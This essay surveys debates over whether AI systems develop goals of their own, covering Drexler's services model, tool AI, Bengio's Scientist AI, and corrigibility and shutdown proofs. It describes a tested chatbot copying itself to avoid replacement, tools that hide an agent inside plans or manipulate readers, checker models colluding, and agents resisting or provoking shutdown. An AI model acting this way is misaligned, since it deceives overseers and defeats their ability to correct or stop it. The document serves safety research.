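Language models have since complicated Drexler's account of AI as a set of specialised services, because a single model can translate, plan and write code. He has acknowledged that they diverged far from anything he had anticipated, although he thinks the account still fits. The specialised parts may now be the same model given different instructions, which makes it easier to give a part a new role but means the parts are no longer independent.

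### The exceptions Drexler allows

The title of Drexler's 2025 essay makes a stronger claim than the essay itself. In a note, Drexler lists several ways AI systems can come to pursue goals or protect themselves, and calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions and design choices.

Imitation is one reason a language model may act as if it wants things. Language models learn from text by and about people who value their lives, seek power and pursue long-term plans, so a model can reproduce this behaviour when the context prompts it. Drexler thinks such patterns vary with context and are easier to change than an animal's drives.

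Drexler points out that in reinforcement learning, people specify the reward, and that the reward changes the system's parameters and is not something the system receives. But people can specify a reward without controlling what the system learns to pursue, which is why Christiano thought the system would likely come to want reward or something correlated with it. In his 2018 talk, Drexler himself warned of "nasty scenarios" if someone gave a reinforcement learner open access to the internet and told it to make money, with no checks.

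He seems most worried about one exception, economic pressure on AI and on the companies that use it, where his note adds the word "beware". A business that competes on speed has a reason to let its AI act without waiting for approval, and to keep the version that pursues profit most persistently.

These exceptions cover a large part of how companies make and use AI today. Companies train language models on human writing, apply reinforcement learning, and sell the results as agents in a competitive market. We can therefore infer less about these systems from Drexler's "default" than it appears. He can still argue that contingent goals are easier to deal with than drives that underlie everything a system does, because developers can change the training or the design. That is plausible, but he doesn't show in his essay how easy those changes would be.

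Drexler also does not think that an AI without goals of its own would be harmless. He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. People selected dogs for companionship and cattle for docility, and developers select AI systems for pleasing people. Social media companies selected algorithms that held people's attention, and Drexler blames those algorithms for addiction and polarisation. An AI could cause this kind of damage by giving people what they seemed to want.

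### Goals from training and goals from evolution

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reached a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. His *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, treats every computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions and has no desires. Simple instructions can still produce behaviour that nobody can foresee. Fortnow cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have a given property. He warns against mistaking this complexity for desire. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

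Readers objected that human brains may also be carrying out computations, in which case following simple instructions doesn't rule out having desires. Soares also predicts that an AI's goal-directed behaviour will come from training. The disagreement is about whether the behaviour would persist when the instructions change, and knowing where it came from doesn't settle this. Evolution gave people a fear of heights, for example, and the fear doesn't go away when someone asks them to climb a ladder.

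The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, says that the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures and the targets of digital systems, which are different things. The drives are non-negotiable, stay the same across situations and serve the creatures' own preservation, while the targets are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context. Boudry writes that today's systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them for anything.

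Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes benefit because they spread if the trick works. A language model in use gains nothing similar, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools people. Boudry therefore thinks the model only appears to deceive, though he grants that this can be worrying enough. His point is weaker for a model still in training, because if it fools whoever is scoring its work, the high score makes the same behaviour more likely in future.

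His two categories also leave out the important possibility that training could give an AI a goal that shapes everything it does, such as pleasing whoever it is talking to, but no wish to survive. That goal would be the AI's own, even though the AI lacked most of what Boudry finds in evolved creatures. He does accept that AI could develop drives like an animal's if it copied itself in the wild through millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

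The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo sets an even stricter condition. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), he says an AI would care about surviving only if it had to maintain itself, with parts that depended on one another and might fail. What a chatbot writes has no effect on whether it keeps existing. Di Paolo thinks a machine with a real stake in its existence would sometimes refuse to work, and might ask to put off a task because it was overheating.

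An assigned goal can produce behaviour that looks like this kind of caring. In July 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that copied itself to another server after researchers said they would replace it. He took this as a sign that it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, although Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's account of its Claude 4 models. Apollo's researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and told it that "Nothing else matters". They also gave it an email that announced the replacement and explained how it could copy itself.

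The researchers supplied the goal, so the test is poor evidence of a will to survive. Hinton replied with the argument for instrumental goals, saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve what people ask of it. The test fits this argument quite well. Even with no goal of its own, the chatbot could have acted against the people replacing it, because its instruction did not allow for them changing their minds. Even if an AI only pursues what people ask, its behaviour depends heavily on how they phrase the request.

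### Krier and the AI Futures Project

Séb Krier, who works at Google, drew on Drexler's ideas to criticise the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments slow AI development down. His seventh objection was that the project held what he calls a "Sand God" view of AI, which assumes that advanced systems will have drives. He questioned whether advanced capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own", though he said he didn't doubt how capable AI could become.

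The project replied in July 2026 with *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. It defended talk of AI motivations by arguing that people inside the leading AI companies also talk this way, and that Dennett's intentional stance is useful for predicting AI systems. On the phrase "unitary entity", it said that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals and values, and that it was unclear how Krier's view differed.

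The existence of many AIs doesn't answer Krier's point, because a thousand AIs could each be a unified agent with drives of its own. Boudry makes the same criticism, arguing that "unitary" describes how coherent each system's goals are, not how many systems there are. The appeal to the intentional stance doesn't settle the matter either. Krier was asking about goals that don't come from the prompt, and a person who had read the prompt could use the stance to predict even an agent that drops its goal whenever the prompt changes.

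The project did have reason to ask for more detail, because Krier mostly referred readers to Drexler and didn't explain what would keep many AI services from acting together as one agent. In the comments below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a member of the project suggested that the central disagreement was about whether AI much smarter than humans is real, though Krier had said that his objection was not about capabilities. Another commenter observed that people who disagree about the world after superintelligence often agree about what the AI could do but disagree about what would follow.

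### Parts that want nothing

Even if Drexler is right that each model does its own job and stops, a system built from such models might still steer persistently toward an outcome. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay gave the strongest version of this argument he could, though he was sceptical of it. In his version, the language model inside an agent might have no worrying goal even though the model and its scaffold together do. As tasks get harder, it becomes more efficient to let the whole system deal with obstacles, so developers keep giving it more room to act. They could eventually have a system with dangerous power to reach its target, without ever having trained a model that had goals about the outside world.

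Companies already work a little like this. Another participant said that they achieve long-term goals although many of their staff think only about the short term. Someone replied that the staff want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. Whichever description is better, a company can pursue the same aim for fifty years even if its entire staff is replaced. Drexler accepts that the problem is open, and writes in a heading in the risks chapter of his 2019 report that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors call for further study".

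The best reply is that although the whole system steers, people can still find its goal and change it. In a scaffold the goal is a line of text, and in Drexler's city it is a plan that the council approved. Drexler adds in his 2025 essay that corrigibility, a system's acceptance of correction or shutdown without working against it, "isn't a problem" when the plans include regular revision. A new plan from the council would then be part of the process, and the agents would have no old goal to defend against it.

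Drexler also argues in the 2019 report that a system of many agents differs in structure from a single agent, and that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. A harmful step would get into the plan for the water mains only if the planner proposed it, the models that look for flaws missed or ignored it, and the council approved it. Those models would be less likely to let the same step through if different companies had built them and one had been trained only to find faults in other models' plans.

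This reply holds only if the separation is real. A city that filled every role with copies of one model would lose much of the protection, because a goal that training had left in the planner would also be in the models checking its plans. Training the whole system together for good results would also be risky, since it could reward any combination of behaviour that worked, including one that misled the council. Greenblatt's reassurance about the agents of 2023 had a similar limit, and a commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* said that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training compute.

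The people in the system also have to keep making real choices. Drexler argued in 2019 that competition gives them little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for a general or a city council, which makes a few large decisions and has time to think about them, but less plausible for a company that makes ten thousand small decisions a day, because every approval takes time and a competitor may have stopped asking for them.

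## The case for AI that answers but does not act

Drexler's services include agents that order pipe and schedule crews, while people make the larger decisions. An older proposal leaves all action to people. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints one of his objections, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but only displays them, so he can follow, change or ignore them.

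A tool in Karnofsky's sense would have no motives to restrain, unlike a dangerous agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. If much more capable AI could work like Google Maps, people could get its help with hard problems without building anything that acts as if it wants things.

### Planning without acting

Karnofsky had sketched such a program in a dialogue with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and scores each one. Its last line reports the action with the highest score. An agent could run the same program with a last line that carries out that action.

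Yudkowsky answered in 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He objected first that no program can go through every possible action. Even a route planner needs a shortcut such as A* search, which explores the most promising roads first, and faster versions don't guarantee the best route. Harder problems need better shortcuts. Proving that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves took 15 years, and finding an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer took another 15. A tool that improved on such results would have to do original computer science and write its own programs. It would therefore have most of the parts of a capable agent, including a model of the world and a powerful search for plans. Its answers would also depend partly on which plans its search could easily generate, not only on what the user wanted.

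His other objection was that a tool's report may be too complex for people to check. The full explanation for one of Deep Blue's pawn moves is a tree of billions of possible positions. If a tool produces a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people who can't verify the reasoning would have to take the plan on faith, and their approval would add little protection.

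Human approval of an AI's plan is most useful when people can easily test the plan before relying on it, and least useful for large plans that they can't reverse. A chemist who can't follow the AI's reasoning can still make the protein it proposes and test it on cells, but a finance minister can't try out a plan for stopping a banking panic, because the panic happens only once.

The designers could tell the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but Yudkowsky thought this would bring new problems. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast accurate. The tool in this example scores its own words by their effect on the reader. Google Maps could not fail in this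 way, because it scores routes on the assumption that somebody drives them.

Yudkowsky allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best design. But he thought that nobody had yet turned the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a safe program, and that doing so would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. He imagines asking a tool for the best way to reach some goal with its controller's resources, such as money, energy and social power. The AI is itself one of these resources, and may be the most effective. For almost any goal, then, the best plan could be to make the tool an agent with that goal. This step might not be obvious from the plan, which could involve copying the AI's software into another system,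 or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

The argument assumes that a plan scores well if it reaches the goal and uses the controller's resources efficiently, that the AI counts as one of those resources, and that the score includes no penalty for the danger of creating a powerful agent. Google Maps can't recommend that it drive the car, because it compares only routes. An AI that advises a small company on doubling its sales isn't limited in this way and could recommend giving the work to an AI agent, which is an ordinary suggestion for a consultant to make in 2026.

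Armstrong also writes that the tool would be "motivated" to get people to make it an agent, which further assumes that the tool scores each possible reply by what will happen after the manager reads it. A reply that hides the agent inside a harmless-looking plan could then score higher than an open one, because the manager is more likely to accept it. If the tool instead scores each plan by what would happen if the company carried it out, it may still put "build an agent" at the top of its list, but the manager can see it there and say no. Armstrong mentions this kind of concealment himself and says that it depends on how people have programmed the tool's preferences.

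A tool that only reports its answers can therefore still be unsafe if it chooses them for the effects they will have, so its designers have to make sure that it doesn't.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for an AI that answers but does not act comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. They argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the preferences, and limits the system's actions to giving probabilities.

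The system has two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories about what causes what and weights them by how well they explain the observations and how short they are. The weight of a theory T given data D is proportional to P(D | T) × 2^(−L), where L is the theory's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The second, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability by averaging over the theories.

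Suppose two theories explain past weather equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. The longer theory gets a quarter of the weight of the shorter one, so their shares are 20% and 80%. If the shorter theory puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90% and the longer one puts it at 10%, the inference machine should answer 74%. With a realistic number of theories, nobody could do this calculation exactly, so a neural network would approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the single correct result, but they expect it to make agents more dangerous.

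Several features of Scientist AI should keep it from acting on goals of its own. One guards against the imitation of human drives, which Drexler listed among his exceptions. The system would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether the sentence is true. It might explain a politician's speech, for example, by the politician's wish to win votes. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that users could ask such a system what it believes rather than what a person would say. He said it might withhold knowledge but thought it would not lie.

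The system would also start afresh with each question and have no memory in which to keep a long-term plan. It would learn from a fixed set of data, so it could improve its training score only by changing its own parameters. Questions that contradict the data are especially dangerous, because no single probability is correct and the system could give any answer without penalty. Another copy of the system would screen out such questions.

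Bengio and colleagues also argue that theories with hidden agendas would have less prior weight because they are longer. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide a theory's prior weight by 1,024. This is a good reason to expect few such theories in the ideal calculation. But the neural network only approximates that calculation, and training could leave a goal in the network even if no theory contains one.

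The design also would not stop a user from turning the system into an agent by carrying out its answers and reporting back the results, as the manager does in the website example. To prevent this, the 2025 proposal relies on safeguards around the system, including a copy of it that blocks any answer it rates as too likely to cause harm.

### Answers that change what they predict

Even a predictor that never acts can affect the world, because people act on its predictions. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor publishes.

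Training on later results would make this worse. One common measure of error is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happens, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0. On this measure, the calm forecast has an expected error of 0.09 and the alarming one an error of about 0.01. If developers kept whichever predictor was more accurate in use, they would select for one that causes bank runs, even if they never asked for that and the predictor did not plan or want to harm banks.

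One remedy in the 2025 proposal, taken from earlier work by Armstrong and others, is to ask about a world in which the answer has no effect. The user asks how likely the bank is to fail if the system's output disappears before anyone reads it. Choosing one forecast over another then gains nothing. A second copy of the system can judge whether showing people the answer would do harm, without altering the answer. The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody saw it. That may be enough for a regulator who reads it in private, but an investor about to publish a price forecast needs to know how the market will react to it.

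Bengio's group has since developed a way to include the reaction. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero's main publication on the design is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The system, now called the Predictor, may forecast the effects of publishing its answers, but its training never rewards or penalises it for those effects.

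The Predictor treats a published answer as something that people set from outside. It can then work out the chance that the bank fails if the published forecast is 10%, if it is 20%, and so on. A forecast q is consistent if the chance of failure, given that q is published, is also q. In the bank example, 10% and 99% are both consistent. The scaffold, which is ordinary code that people can inspect, must choose between them using written criteria, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. Somebody still has to set those criteria, but others can see what was decided.

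Under the training rule, developers may add the bank's fate to the data for a later training run, as one more fact to explain, but they may not choose between versions of the Predictor by how their forecasts turned out in use. A business would find this hard to obey because it would normally keep the version that made its customers the most money. After many rounds, it could be selecting forecasts for their effects.

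The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical test for this neutrality, which it calls consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely from the Predictor's starting point, swapping them should make no difference to its training. The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, and whose movement published forecasts can influence. A neutral predictor can't steer the marker toward a point five steps to the right, because it would have to push equally toward the point five steps to the left. The test rules out much steering, but a neutral predictor could still steer the marker to the centre, which is its own mirror image.

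### LawZero's safety argument

Neutral training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the probability of a specified harm above a chosen limit, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. They prove that the probability of training producing such a predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share.

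They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes that all contribute to the same outcome. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it approves 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

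Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their proof doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption. A predictor that had never learned to recognise slow manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, 1% would make every mistake. The argument works best against harm that requires many unrelated errors, but a single blind spot can produce many errors that look like a coordinated plan.

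The proof also assumes that C is limited, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors, and finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The paper reports no experiments. It describes what the step that separates facts from claims must do, but does not give a finished method for it. It also does not rule out that the network's internal workings could contain a goal that does not appear in its explanations.

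LawZero's 2026 experiments include a study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. According to LawZero, researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models read one sentence of a text, and the models could often identify the sentence. One such disturbance is also a standard training technique, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. The study supports LawZero's worry about current models but doesn't test its proposed alternative, Scientist AI. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

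Bengio is more optimistic than this record alone justifies. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January as "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. The published work gives a serious reason to think so and lists conditions that a real system would have to meet, but it doesn't yet include a system that meets them.

### Why people may choose agents anyway

A tool that works could still lose to agents in the market. Karnofsky had expected AI to develop as a source of advice because most software does. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. A computer moves data around its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that require their input, but getting that input is often more trouble than it is worth.

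The independent writer Gwern Branwen developed this into a broader case in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first of Gwern's two reasons is economic. People usually want a result, but a tool leaves them with work to do. A company whose AI fixes website faults overnight will do better than one whose AI writes a report for an engineer to read in the morning. As AI gets faster and more reliable, the person who approves each step accounts for a larger share of the cost and delay.

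Gwern's second reason is that agents will also be better at answering questions. Thinking and learning involve choices about which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, what to look up and which experiment to run. Suppose someone asks whether two drugs are dangerous together. A system that makes a single fixed calculation from what it already knows will often do worse than one that searches for trials, finds that they disagree, and spends more time on the best of them. The methods that teach an AI to act in the world can also teach it to make these choices, so taking away its ability to act would also make it less intelligent.

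Scientist AI accepts part of this argument. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer chooses which possible facts to consider before the Predictor answers. The 2025 proposal describes a generator that suggests the experiments most likely to settle a question, and people then carry them out. These components make choices, but their designers would train them to explain data or reduce uncertainty, not to bring about some state of the world. Gwern's point therefore shows that good inference needs well-chosen steps, but it leaves open whether inference needs an agent with aims beyond the question.

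The difference gets harder to maintain as the AI's steps have more effect outside the computer. Choosing which theory to consider has no such effect, but running an experiment does, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI could tamper with its sources of information to reduce its uncertainty. A tool that is allowed only to think is easier to keep neutral than one that is also allowed to search, buy data or order laboratory work, but it will sometimes give worse answers.

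By late 2026 the market has gone largely as Gwern expected. The leading companies sell agents that write software, browse the web and do other work that takes many steps. Even a chatbot that people use only to ask questions often decides what to search for and how long to reason. But tools remain common where users need only an answer. Drexler's example was translation, and Bengio and colleagues point to protein structure prediction, where a biologist just wants to know a protein's shape.

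None of this shows that people cannot build a powerful AI that only answers. Yudkowsky argued that it would be harder than it sounds, Armstrong's argument depends on how the tool scores plans, and Gwern's technical argument implies that such an AI would be less capable, though nobody has measured by how much. There is much stronger evidence that people will not choose such an AI for most work, but that depends on customers, companies and governments, and could change. The 2025 proposal argues that only global coordination can end the race to build agents, and expresses the hope that agreement will be easier if people can get many of the benefits more safely.

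LawZero's current plans do not depend on tools replacing agents. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) presents Scientist AI as a research aid and as a guardrail that would block other systems' harmful actions. A guardrail doesn't have to do an agent's work, so companies could buy both. But the 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. That is a demanding standard for a nonprofit that intends to train its system from scratch while much richer companies keep improving their agents.

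According to the same statement, LawZero is now working on agentic extensions, in which separate code would take actions and the Predictor would check them. If this works, the Predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the whole system would steer toward outcomes. The system's designers would then have to decide whose instructions it should follow.

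## The case for AI whose only aim is to follow instructions

An AI that acts has to steer toward some goal, but that goal could be whatever its principals (the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow) currently ask for. Such an AI would keep working around obstacles, so it would want things in Soares's sense. But the only goal of its own would be to do what its principals ask. They would assign all its other goals, and it would drop those when the instructions changed. If people could build this AI, it would carry out hard projects and still stop when they told it to.

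### An easier target than human values

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, argues that developers are more likely to succeed in building an AI whose only aim is to follow instructions than one that shares human values. Philosophers still disagree about what is good, and Herd doubts that anyone will soon specify it well enough for an AI that runs the world without supervision. An AI that follows instructions doesn't need the answer in advance, because the people instructing it can ask for improvements that are easy to agree on and leave the harder questions for later.

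The AI needs to understand what people mean. Herd estimated that language models already did so more than 90% of the time when he wrote, and thought that checking could catch many of the remaining mistakes. He calls the goal "do what I mean and check", and compares the AI to a good employee. If the boss asks for higher sales of one product, a good employee doesn't get them by taking customers from the company's other product. If the boss asks for a European division, the employee brings back several plans before spending the budget, because each plan would rule out other things the boss might want.

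Principals could also instruct the AI to tell the truth about itself. Before an upgrade, they could ask how the change might affect its behaviour and cancel the upgrade if they didn't like the answer. Herd thinks a partly obedient AI could help people make it more obedient this way. This wouldn't work with an AI that was already deceiving its principals. The process would also take time, and Herd assumes AI will need months or years to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

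Herd expects companies to attempt this whether or not it is wise, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask. A reader who agreed with him imagined a chatbot that ignored its user's request and did whatever was best for humanity instead, which few people would subscribe to.

An obedient AI leaves power with people, and Herd thinks this is the plan's most likely point of failure. Somebody could order an AI to take over the world before a rival's AI did. Even if the people instructing the AI mean well, they might not benefit from its advice. Another reader doubted that telling an AI to be truthful would help people who don't really want to hear the truth.

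### What one instruction leaves open

Suppose that on Monday the manager of a small company tells an agent to "keep this site online until Friday". The instruction is simple, but it leaves a lot undecided.

| | What happens | What the instruction doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The home page loads, but customers can't pay. | Whether the site counts as online |
| Means | The number of visitors triples on Tuesday. | Whether the agent may rent more servers, switch off the search box or take computing power from the payroll system |
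| Side effects | A security update requires a ten-minute restart. | Whether staying online is worth leaving the site open to attack |
| Conflicts | The finance director has capped spending at $200, and the manager wants the site up at any cost. | Whose instruction takes priority |
| Countermands | On Wednesday, an email from an unknown address says to take the site down. | Who can cancel the instruction, and how the agent should check |

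An agent could obey the sentence and still do harm in every row. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which described how the company wanted its models to behave, has a shorter example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025).

A rule about who outranks whom can settle many of the conflicts. OpenAI calls its rule the chain of command. In the current version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. But the manager and the finance director might both be users, and then the agent would need to know how the company divides authority. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, points out that engineers can't decide alone whose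 interests come first, because that is partly a question of governance.

The other rows depend on what it means to follow an instruction, and there are at least three possibilities. The literal instruction is the plain meaning of the words. The intended instruction is what the manager meant on Monday, which was probably that customers should be able to buy things all week. The currently endorsed instruction is what she stands by now.

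On Wednesday, the manager might learn that the site is exposing customers' addresses and tell the agent to take it down. Her instruction on Monday was to keep it online, both as she worded it and as she meant it. As with the cancelled website move, the new order would be an obstacle to an agent that aimed to follow Monday's instruction in either sense, but not to one that aimed at what she currently endorses.

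The case is harder if the agent discovers the leak first. It can predict that the manager would want the site offline, but she hasn't said so. If the agent waits, more addresses leak. If it acts on its prediction, it has started to follow the instructions it thinks she ought to give, and it could justify almost anything in the same way.

OpenAI takes a middle position in the version of the Spec it published in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while one that decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should bring up what the person may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". In the website case,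 the agent would tell the manager about the leak and ask what to do. If it couldn't reach her, it might need advance permission for a small, reversible step, such as hiding the page that shows the addresses.

Even an AI that aims only to follow current instructions could go wrong if it tried to follow as many as possible. According to Herd, it might gather power so that it could carry out any future order, steer its principals toward orders that were easy to obey, or resist shutdown because it can't follow instructions while it is off. Designers might limit how hard the AI pursues obedience, or choose a slightly different goal.

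### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed an AI whose single overriding objective is to keep its principals able to understand, guide, correct and stop it (Potham and Harms, 2025, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*). If a principal asks this AI to maximise company profits, it asks what the time frame is and which methods are acceptable, and makes sure the principal can change or halt the project at any time.

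This goes beyond following instructions, because the AI also looks for mistakes that nobody has asked about. In one of the paper's examples, an agent notices an open refrigerator door. If somebody left it open on purpose, they can easily open it again, but if it was an accident, the food will spoil irreversibly. So the agent closes the door and tells its principal. In another example, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure. Giving the cans away may well be kinder, but the agent was pursuing something other than its principal's control.

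The same rule applies to terrible orders. Harms accepts that if a principal told such an AI to build a biological weapon, it should check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then build it. He would therefore restrict the role of principal to a few trustworthy people. The public would only be users, and the principals could tell the AI to refuse dangerous requests from them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. Harms's AI would not be submissive, but it would still obey a legitimate principal with bad intentions.

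Harms thinks it would be a mistake to also give an AI good values so that it would refuse some instructions. As Harms explained in an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, an AI whose goal was to make the world good, or that cared about any other task for its own sake, would have the same reason to resist shutdown as Omohundro's chess robot. Harms blames this conflict for earlier researchers' failure to design a useful AI that would accept being switched off.

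Even a small additional goal could be dangerous. Harms imagines an AI that cares 99% about corrigibility and 1% about making paperclips. Escaping from the laboratory would be very bad for corrigibility but very good for making paperclips, because the AI could then make an enormous number of them. Harms told Wiblin that we don't know which goal would outweigh the other.

Training is imprecise, so developers who aimed for pure corrigibility might well get this mixture. Harms hopes they could recover from it. An AI with slightly wrong values will usually try to keep them, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, but a mostly corrigible AI will help its principals find and fix the part that isn't corrigible. Potham and Harms call this an attractor basin, since an AI that starts near the target would tend to move toward it. This only works if the AI starts out corrigible enough, and Harms says nobody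 knows how much is enough. He calls the whole project "extremely dangerous" and would prefer that people not build such powerful AI yet.

### When deferring is only a means

An AI might also defer because it wants to help people and isn't sure what they want. Its deference would then be an instrumental goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea with a simple model called the off-switch game, in which an AI wants whatever is best for a person. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

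Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 7 on average:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

A person who always judged correctly would allow the action when it was good and stop it when it was bad. Deferring to that person would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the AI has a good reason to leave the switch alone.

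Real people make mistakes. If the person gets it wrong at rate e, they stop a good action with probability e and allow a bad one with the same probability. The value of deferring falls to:

9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is worth 7.9, so the AI should wait for their decision. At 20%, deferring is worth only 6.8, and the AI does better by acting without asking.

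Certainty also removes the reason to defer. An AI that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from deferring. Deferring gains it nothing even if the person is perfect, and leaves it worse off if the person ever makes mistakes.

The AI might be certain and wrong, in which case it most needs correction but is least likely to accept it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI, cites work by Ryan Carey showing that the result fails when an AI starts with mistaken beliefs about people's values or judgment. In one example, the AI thinks the chance of harm is 1% when it is really 10%. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and that deferring to someone who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 8.89, so it acts, although the true probabilities favour deferring.

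According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognised another limit. An AI that can learn what the person wants in some other way may prefer to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. In this game, people are useful to the AI as a source of information, so it has no reason to leave them in control once it has a better source.

The off-switch game is a good argument for keeping AI uncertain about what people want. It also supports Harms's view that deference should not depend on another goal, because each of these failures happens when the AI calculates that deferring no longer helps. If the AI values deference for its own sake, a person's poor judgment doesn't give it a reason to stop deferring.

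### What researchers proved about shutdown

In 2015, Soares and three colleagues examined the shutdown problem in the paper that introduced corrigibility as a research topic. They considered an agent that scores outcomes one way during normal operation and another way after someone presses a shutdown button.

The difficulty is balancing the two scores. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from keeping the website online until Friday. It will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if shutting down is worth 0 points, and try to get someone to press it if shutting down is worth 150. Harms told Wiblin that such an AI might switch itself off immediately, or act "really spooky" so that people would switch it off.

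Soares and his colleagues studied a correction that makes the two scores equal, so that the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with people, but also any reason to keep the button working. If a software update would break the button and preventing that would lower the agent's score by a single point, the agent would let the button break. It would also have no reason to ensure that new agents it built obeyed the button. The researchers found no design that met all of their requirements, though they didn't prove that none could exist.

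The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved more general results in 2024. EA Crux Project's *Corrigibility Failure* reports that, under his theorems, agents that meet a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed. The theorems also show that patience conflicts with being easy to shut down, because a more patient agent will sacrifice more to influence the button.

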